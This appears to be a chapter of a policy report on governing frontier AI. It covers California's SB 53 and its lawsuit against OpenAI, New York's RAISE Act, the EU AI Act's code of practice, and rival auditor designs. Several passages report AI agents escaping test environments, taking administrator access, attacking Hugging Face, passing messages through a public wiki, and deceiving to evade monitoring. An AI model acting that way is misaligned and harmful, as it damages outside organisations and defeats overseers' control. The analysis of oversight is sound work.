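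The argument is persuasive if the state can check the disclosures it receives. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that it mostly cannot, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The paper also quotes Newsom himself as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

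SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but only narrowly. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, and once she has made an initial case, the developer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. But the law covers only employees who work on assessing or managing the most serious risks. It protects what they tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and does not mention outside evaluators. If OpenAI did dismiss three researchers over what they told METR, as one of them says, SB 53 would probably not have helped them.

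### The first year

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. In November, Singer and colleagues wrote that California still had to make basic design choices about which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also want the state to build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

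Anthropic made the last of these more pressing on the day the Carnegie report came out, when it told securities regulators that it had met its automated-research threshold. No provision of SB 53 takes effect when a company meets such a threshold. Anthropic must still follow its own legally binding framework and keep sending the state summaries of its risk assessments, but nobody in California gains the power to inspect the company or ask it to wait.

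Those summaries deserve more attention than they get, because they cover what a developer does with its models internally. Large developers send them, usually every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services, which had little to do with AI before SB 53. The office also receives the incident reports, which are exempt from public-records laws, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The public will get an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. Secrecy may encourage companies to report candidly, as INPO argues about nuclear inspections. But the nuclear regulator can inspect a plant itself, while the Office of Emergency Services has to rely on what developers send.

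In late 2025 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The state is recruiting from a small pool. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, Michael Chen has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI. Cuéllar also helped lead the expert group whose advice shaped SB 53. These moves are a likely route to regulatory capture, though there is nothing improper about them, and a regulator that refused to hire anyone with industry connections might not find anyone competent.

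### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework. It differs mainly in enforcement. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, and the maximum penalty is $1m for a first violation and $3m for a repeat violation. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to oversee frontier AI developers and write further rules. California has no equivalent. Because the office can add requirements without a new statute, New York's approach better answers the objection that rules lag behind the technology, provided that the legislature watches how the office uses that power.

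### What California alleges against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI's business and the foundation that controls it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It says the company tested the models in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also describes an attack in which swarms of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

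The complaint emphasizes that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards when it experiments on its models. There is a good reason to do this, since a developer cannot measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. But once the safeguards are off, safety depends on a secure test environment and on someone noticing when an agent leaves it. The state's allegations on those two points are much more serious.

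According to the complaint, OpenAI recently told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that opened a forbidden web page and an agent that broke into a government database might each count as one incident, depending on how OpenAI defines losing control.

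The state and the company also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta announced his investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports.

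### Two old laws and a new kind of accident

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI broke this law by making misleading statements about safety and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. To win on the claim about misleading statements, the state will need to compare what OpenAI said about its testing with what the company was doing. Courts often make this kind of comparison, and a judge can do so without deciding how dangerous AI is.

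The public-nuisance claim is more ambitious. A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory that fills a neighbourhood with smoke. California cities and counties used the doctrine against former makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305m towards dealing with the paint in homes. But Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend that state's nuisance law to the marketing of opioid painkillers.

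The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI could reply that testing is very valuable because it is how developers discover what a model can do. Both can be right, since the state objects only to unsafe testing. It is harder for the state to show that a break-in at one company, which injured nobody, affected enough people to support its claim. The state argues in its complaint that anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet is now at risk. Its claim is therefore largely about future harm, which is difficult to prove.

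Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits are hard to estimate, since OpenAI presumably earned nothing from the break-in itself. He is also seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, that would come to $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But a court can count each misleading statement as a separate violation, which can make the total much larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302m in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

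At least eight states were already suing OpenAI when California filed its lawsuit, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those cases concern harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users, while California's concerns what happens inside the company before it releases anything. Attorney General Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter a week after filing, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, but the case had not moved beyond allegations.

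### OpenAI's claim that California singled it out

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta have reported incidents of their own and California has not sued them over those. An order against OpenAI alone would also leave its competitors free to keep testing as before.

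The argument that every laboratory has the same problem is weaker as a legal defence, because courts do not assume that a common practice is safe. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because his tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although most other tug owners did not supply them either. The case concerned seaworthiness and does not bind a California judge deciding a nuisance claim, but its reasoning easily applies to one. If every laboratory has the same problem, the remedy is to make all of them fix it. Bonta also has an obvious reason to begin with OpenAI, whose agents carried out the largest known attack.

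The suit is some evidence that California is not too dependent on AI companies to confront them. According to the Los Angeles Times, the industry attracted $366bn in venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. But Bonta answers to voters, who would notice if that investment left the state.

### Where SB 53 fits

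The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and its opening pages do not mention SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 by treating a breach of it as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But Bonta did not bring a separate claim under SB 53, even though OpenAI is one of the few companies the legislature meant it to cover.

The wording of SB 53 suggests why. When Wiener was promoting an earlier version of the bill, a California State Senate press release gave major cyberattacks and loss of control of a model as examples of incidents developers would have to report. In the final text, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack caused neither, and its damage fell far short of the $1bn that would make it a catastrophe. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring,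 but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which OpenAI's lawyers could dispute at length. Since incident reports are confidential, outsiders do not know whether OpenAI reported any of the 80 cases under the law.

Another weakness of the deadline is that the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report than a careful one. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

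SB 53 also does not offer the remedy that Bonta most wants, an order to improve a test environment. It provides for fines instead. It penalizes a developer for breaking its published framework, whereas the complaint refers to internal policies, which may contain promises that the framework does not. The law is still useful because a company that says nothing about safety cannot easily mislead anyone. SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks, and a future attorney general can test the statements in them against the evidence.

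### What a court can add

Disclosure leaves it to readers to act on what a company reveals. A judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath, with penalties for refusing. That power matters in a dispute about unanswered subpoenas. Testimony in Musk's lawsuit by the chair of OpenAI's safety committee is the only reason the public knows that the committee twice asked for a delay. If the state wins, the judge could also require secure test environments or continuous monitoring, and punish the company if it doesn't comply.

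But judges can act only when someone brings a case alleging that the defendant has broken the law or is about to. California's law lets a judge forbid a practice that a company has only proposed, so the state doesn't always have to wait for damage. It still needs evidence, and without inspectors inside the developers, that evidence will usually come from an accident or a broken promise. This case depended on Hugging Face noticing that somebody was attacking it.

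The Federal Trade Commission can start earlier, and it can demand documents before it accuses anyone. It is already investigating several frontier AI developers, so a company would find it harder to complain of being singled out. Federal law bans unfair and deceptive practices in terms similar to California's. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so it tends to negotiate an order and seek a fine if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5bn in 2019 for violating it. The order required regular outside assessments, and in 2017 the accounting firm Facebook hired found the company's privacy controls effective.

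The commission may also not want to slow developers down, if the official who spoke of winning the race is typical of its leadership. Bonta has been more willing to fight, but litigation is slow. Musk's federal case against OpenAI took 21 months to reach a verdict, and a developer can release several generations of models in that time. California and OpenAI may well settle before a verdict, in which case the state could get new safeguards at the company while much of the evidence stayed private.

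## The European Union's binding duties and negotiated code

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, can make a frontier AI developer open its models for inspection, fine the company or take a model off the market. Unlike California's attorney general, it can do this without first persuading a judge. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026 under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act gives developers a short list of duties, and a voluntary code of practice describes one detailed way to carry them out.

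### Which models the Act covers

The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), these are the most advanced models at any given time and any others with an equivalent impact, and only a handful of companies make them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the law presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. It can change the threshold without a new statute, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

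Under the EU AI Act's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a developer of such a model must:

- test it, including by attacking it to look for weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it.

The developer must also tell the Commission when it knows it is building such a model. These duties apply even if the developer releases the model openly. The risks include biological and chemical weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

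The Commission's AI Office supervises all this. It had 40 safety staff before the new powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is a small team to supervise several of the world's richest companies, though it can draw on the 60 members of the Scientific Panel. A simple majority of the panel can send the Commission a formal alert about a model, which allows the Commission to demand documents or start an evaluation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

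### How the experts wrote the code

A duty to "assess and reduce" risk does not specify how much testing is enough. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) puts their number at 13. The experts worked for nine months and published three drafts before the final text of July 2025. About 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, could comment on the drafts and attend working groups. The experts also held separate workshops with the companies that build the models.

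Two chapters of the code cover transparency and copyright, and apply to all general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it agrees to the following process:

1. It writes a safety framework that sets out which levels of risk it will accept, and gives the AI Office a copy.
2. It identifies the systemic risks of each model. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation.
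3. It tests the model and compares the results with its own limits. It can go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.
4. It sends the AI Office a report explaining that judgement, with the evidence, when it puts the model on the market.
5. It watches for problems afterwards and reports serious incidents. It has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

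Independent evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, must test the model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and finds none. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

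Exempting similar models makes sense for minor updates, since repeating every test would take up the time of scarce evaluators. The exemption for companies that search for an evaluator and fail to find one is easier to abuse. Few organisations can do this work, and a company could offer terms that good evaluators would refuse. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the company had made a serious effort to find one.

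### What signing gains, and who refused

Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The EU AI Act's *General-purpose AI models* requires those that do not sign to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signing does not give developers immunity, but *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that companies expect it to bring lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

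The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI called other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as over-reach, while Google signed but warned about the Act's possible side effects.

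Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not listed as signatories either. The Act's duties still apply to any qualifying model Meta sells in Europe, whereas a company that did not sign the Seoul commitments had no obligations under them. By not signing the code, Meta has given up the simplest way of showing that it meets those duties.

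### The Commission's powers and its record so far

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes four powers that the Commission gained in August. The Commission has publicly used only one of them against developers of general-purpose models.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Ask for documents, and fine a developer for false, incomplete or misleading answers | Requests in late August and more questions in November |
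| Evaluate a model | Test it or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer that refuses access | None announced |
| Order changes | Require a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fine a breach | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | None announced |

In the earlier example, releasing a model early was worth a net $1bn to the firm. A 3% fine would outweigh that gain if the Commission was certain to catch the firm and its turnover was above about $33bn. If the chance of being caught was 50%, turnover would have to be above about $67bn.

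The European Commission's power to evaluate goes further than anything developers have offered voluntarily. Under its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can demand source code, model weights and every level of access that employees have. It can also make a company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were looking at. When it chooses outside experts, it must consider any contract they have had with the developer, or with another one, in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto of the kind OpenAI often kept in its November agreements. The rule on contracts makes it harder to appoint the most experienced testers of frontier models, many of whom have recently worked for a developer.

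In an emergency, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law. It normally takes a much gentler approach, starting with technical discussions with developers, which its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls a "first tool of choice". It can also turn promises made in a formal dialogue into binding commitments.

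### From the August requests to the November questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq, the other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal discussions. The safety inquiry was therefore narrower than that figure suggests.

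On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. OpenAI had acknowledged the episode publicly two days earlier, but Cornelißen cites a report that its leaders had known for weeks. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the incident report had arrived, which matters because filing it late could itself break the law.

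Four days later Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their house in order, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The EU's cybersecurity agency already had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments.

By October the inquiry had focused on OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself.

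On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Portuguese journalists that it still lacked a complete picture, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. As in California, a reporting deadline that starts when the developer notices an incident does little to reveal incidents the developer has missed.

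### Whether the Act reaches a laboratory accident

The Act may not apply to the break-ins that prompted these questions. It excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as quoted in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. According to Constantin, some lawyers think this exclusion covers testing.

The Commission has a reasonable reply for any model that was already on sale when it escaped, because the exclusion covers only the period before release. It can also argue that the law applies during development, since developers must notify it while they are still building a model, but that duty does not require them to run tests securely. The Commission would have a much weaker case over an experimental model that the company never sold in Europe. The attack on Hugging Face took place about three weeks before the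 enforcement powers began, so a fine for the attack itself could face another challenge. A failure to report or fix problems after 2 August would be easier to punish.

The exclusion is meant to let university researchers try out ideas without needing a compliance department. But it is poorly suited to agents that can attack other organisations during a test. A company can cause that damage without having any European customers, and withdrawing its products from the European market would not stop the experiment.

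### Did industry soften the code?

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that big technology companies had privileged access to the drafting. Developers could discuss the text with the experts in their own workshops, while most other participants had to compete for attention in very large online meetings. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination and automated AI research among the systemic risks. Neither is among the four risks that every signatory must now consider, though developers must still look for other risks their models might pose. Automated research has since become one of Anthropic's most pressing concerns.

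These changes are consistent with successful lobbying but do not prove it. The experts may have decided that discrimination belonged under other laws, or that the loss-of-control category already covered the worst results of automated research. They also had good reason to talk to developers, who knew how the tests worked.

Meta's refusal to sign suggests that industry did not get everything it wanted, but companies also complain about weak rules, so the code's content is better evidence. The code makes outside evaluation of models the default, which is stricter than most of the voluntary frameworks that SaferAI scored, even if industry weakened the code during negotiations. It is weakest on acceptable risk, which each developer still judges against limits it has chosen.

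### Does the law burden European firms?

The opposite complaint is that Europe is regulating an industry it barely has. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to suspend major parts of the Act for two years. The EU has since postponed the duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to 2027 and 2028, but not the duties on the most advanced models.

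Few European firms have to meet the duties for systemic risk. The Commission estimated in 2024 that training a model above the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and most of the companies that can afford this are American. A company that can afford to train such a model can usually afford to test it too.

More European developers may join them, however. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power triples. At that rate, a developer that now trains its models with a tenth of the threshold's computing power would pass it in just over two years, while still far behind the frontier. The penalties could also hit small firms harder. The €15m maximum exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with a turnover below €500m, so a developer with a turnover of €100m could in theory lose 15% of it. Fines must be proportionate, and the Commission can raise the threshold. If it neither keeps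 fines proportionate nor adjusts the threshold sensibly, the complaint will become much more convincing.

Both criticisms could be right. Large companies can influence a code and absorb the cost of following it, while smaller rivals have less say and pay more relative to their size. Raising the threshold in time would help smaller firms without weakening the duties of the largest.

### What a law and a code do for each other

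Companies can ignore a voluntary code, and a detailed statute can become outdated as the technology changes. The European arrangement deals with both problems reasonably well. A developer that rejects the code still has its legal duties, and the Commission can have the code revised without asking the legislature to reopen the Act. Enforcing a company's own framework gives the company a reason to promise less, but the arrangement weakens that incentive because a developer that cut its framework down too far would no longer meet the code.

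Neither benefit extends to the exclusion for research, which no revision of the code can remove. The arrangement also does not solve the problem of evidence. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to check claims about computing power and test results. Hungary has proposed putting external evaluators inside the laboratories, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

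The Commission is more accountable than a company's trustees or an industry body because the European Parliament can dismiss it and the EU's courts can cancel its fines. It also has to be willing to confront American companies, whose government criticised the code. It has done so under a different law, fining Google €890m in July 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the first months of enforcement will shape whether developers take the code seriously or treat it as a gesture.

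The Commission could more easily bring its first case over incident reporting than over how dangerous a model is. If the answers to its November questions show that a company knew about a serious incident and delayed reporting it after 2 August, the Commission could fine the company for the delay alone.

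## Auditors required by law: who licenses them and who pays

The European Commission can appoint the experts who evaluate a model, but American states have so far left that choice to the developer. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but it will not license the auditors. California will keep a register of auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. In both states, the client will choose and pay the auditor.

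### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law borrows much from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but unlike them it requires an independent audit. The Illinois law's heaviest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500m in the previous year. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and some other duties begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that crosses the threshold after the audits begin has 90 days before its first one is due.

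The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law's rules on safety frameworks and followed its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Senate, requires a report describing any material departures and recommending improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior people with enough authority are in charge of them.

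Each framework has to cover ten subjects, such as how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it protects model weights, and how it manages the risk that a model in internal use will get around its controls. The last subject is valuable because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, not after a release. But the developer only has to describe its approach to each subject, so an auditor can criticise a company for failing to follow its framework, but not for how weak the framework is.

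The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents that are published with redactions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The Senate's text does not define "financial interest", so lawyers may argue over whether the term covers a firm like Accenture, which evaluates Claude and also makes money by helping businesses use AI.

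The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must explain what kind of material it removed and why. In the Senate's text, officials who ask for the report also get it "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected the state to hold some. If it doesn't, the officials enforcing the law will know no more about an audit than the public does.

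Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, the same as in New York. These penalties apply to a developer that breaks its own framework or skips the audit. If a thorough audit costs more than $1m, paying the fine for skipping the first one would be cheaper, although the bad publicity might cost more than the audit. Neither the auditor nor the state can order the company to fix what the audit finds.

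The Senate's text also gives employees no explicit protection for speaking to the auditor. Like SB 53, it protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report them to the auditor. This gap matters more in Illinois because the law there requires an audit, and the auditor will need candid answers from staff.

### What California enacted

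In California, Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026, but they will have little effect before 2028. SB 813 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 what an auditor must show to become an independent verification organisation. In the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, this term means an auditor whose expertise the agency has recognised, and no developer has to hire one. In most proposals, the term means a private body that the government licenses to certify developers against public goals.

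Earlier drafts went much further, as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. One would have let private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards counts as relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. This change is fairer to victims, because under the earlier draft a careless audit could have protected a careless developer. It also removes most of a developer's reason to hire one of these organisations.

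The second law, AB 1405, creates the register. From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of companies' compliance with state AI law must register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the final terms. An auditor must describe its services and methods to register, but the agency does not have to test the auditor's competence. An auditor cannot audit a system that it helped to build, or assign anyone who worked on the subject for the client in the previous 12 months. Its report must list anything it could not examine. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register, after giving it a chance to fix the problem.

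The legislature also softened AB 1405's rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. A draft would have barred them from doing so for 12 months after an audit. The final law only forbids individual auditors to discuss a job with the client while the audit is under way, so they can start work there the week after it ends. It also states that reasonable pay for an audit does not by itself compromise an auditor's independence. Legislators had little choice about that if clients were to keep paying, but it exempts the financial interest that undermined audits in Gujarat. The auditor gives its report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

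The register could be expensive for small auditors. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5m to $10m a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The agency can charge fees to cover its reasonable costs. If the estimate still held and 20 auditors split the cost equally, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. A small university team probably could not afford that, though a nonprofit with METR's donors could.

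Other states are taking smaller steps. Virginia's legislature has asked a commission to recommend a licensing law, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised on the Illinois and California bills. Connecticut will let a state department approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot. Their certificates will help companies in court but won't fully protect them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". Congress also has bills on the subject.

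### Rival designs for an overseer

Gillian Hadfield, the law professor who spoke with Anthropic about its trust, favours a system she calls regulatory markets. The government would set safety outcomes and license competing private regulators to pursue them. Developers would have to pay one of these regulators for oversight. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the reasoning: legislators understand AI less well than the laboratories do, while private specialists are closer to the technology and have to keep up with it to stay in business. Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, proposed a version called private governance. The nonprofit Fathom turned his proposal into model legislation and also backed SB 813.

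Competition makes private regulators efficient only if developers want strict oversight. A developer that mainly wants permission to release its model will look for the regulator most likely to grant it. The government is supposed to prevent this by checking outcomes, but that is difficult with catastrophes because a strict regulator and a lenient one could both go ten years without a disaster. The lenient one would also have been cheaper. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) adds that the government would have to develop and run its own tests to know whether the private regulators were getting the right answers. It would then be doing much of the work it had hoped to delegate.

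Mark Thomas, a recent Harvard law graduate, wants a self-regulatory organisation, which is an industry body with compulsory membership and binding rules, supervised by a government agency. His model is FINRA, to which more than 3,000 American brokerage firms must belong. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3bn budget, and it can fine a member or bar it from the business for life. The Securities and Exchange Commission can change FINRA's rules, and members can appeal to the commission and then to the courts.

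*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a private body that every company with a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to join. Members' models would have to pass safety tests even if the companies meant to use them only internally. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so that no developer could threaten its budget. Staff engineers would earn about $1m a year. Thomas doubts that Congress would ever pay civil servants that much, which is one of his main reasons for preferring a private body to an agency. The European Commission's AI Office has only 40 safety staff, which lends his view some support.

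The essay in AI Frontiers, which the Institute for Law & AI has republished, proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer's safety has to pay for any resulting accident, whereas an auditor collects the same fee either way. But insurers rarely cover true catastrophes. Thomas notes that the American pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500m, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft, with the government providing further cover above that. Insurers also failed for years to improve their customers' cybersecurity, and eventually succeeded by requiring well-known basics such as prompt software updates. This suggests they would be better at enforcing established safeguards than at finding new dangers.

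In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for GovAI but expressing his own view, Wills prefers to give the job to the government itself. He would forbid companies to train models above a certain size unless they accept supervision like that of banks. Officials could read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff at any level. They could start with informal advice and, if that failed, delay a release or revoke a licence. Wills thinks this suits a technology that nobody understands well yet, because supervisors can learn before they write detailed rules. He accepts that so much discretion could make their decisions arbitrary, and that the secrets they collect would attract hackers.

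### One failed monitoring system

To compare the designs, suppose an auditor discovers that a developer's system for watching its own agents misses a fifth of the actions it should catch. Repairing it would delay a release by three months and cost the developer $50m. Leaving it alone adds a 1-in-100 chance of a break-in that does $10bn of damage, for an expected loss of $100m. The public would want the developer to wait. (All the figures are invented.)

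| | Who learns of the fault | Who can order a repair | Who loses money by staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | The developer, then the state and the public in redacted form | Nobody; the attorney general can seek a fine if the fault breaks the developer's framework | Nobody, unless the auditor's reputation suffers later |
| Licensed private regulator | The regulator, and the government if it checks | The regulator, by refusing its approval | The regulator, if the government finds out and revokes its licence |
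| Self-regulatory organisation | Its examiners and board, and the supervising agency | The organisation, or the agency if it fails to act | Nobody directly, though the agency could penalise the organisation |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, by refusing cover | The insurer, up to the limit of its policy |
| Government supervision | The supervisors | The supervisors | Nobody |

A licensed private regulator has the most to lose from staying silent about a client's problems, but it also has a good financial reason to risk it. Suppose it has five clients, each worth $4m a year for the next five years, or $100m altogether. If it refuses approval and the client leaves, it still has $80m of business. If it stays silent, it keeps the full $100m unless the government finds out and closes it down. A regulator that cared only about money would therefore stay silent if it thought the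 chance of being caught was below 20%, so a government that reviewed one audit in ten would not deter it.

The obvious remedy is to stop developers from switching regulators. If the government assigned each developer a regulator for five years at a fixed fee, the regulator would lose no income by reporting a fault, and even a small chance of losing its licence would be enough to keep it honest. This would give up much of the competition that is supposed to make regulatory markets work, but on this evidence it looks worthwhile, since private regulators could still compete for the government's approval.

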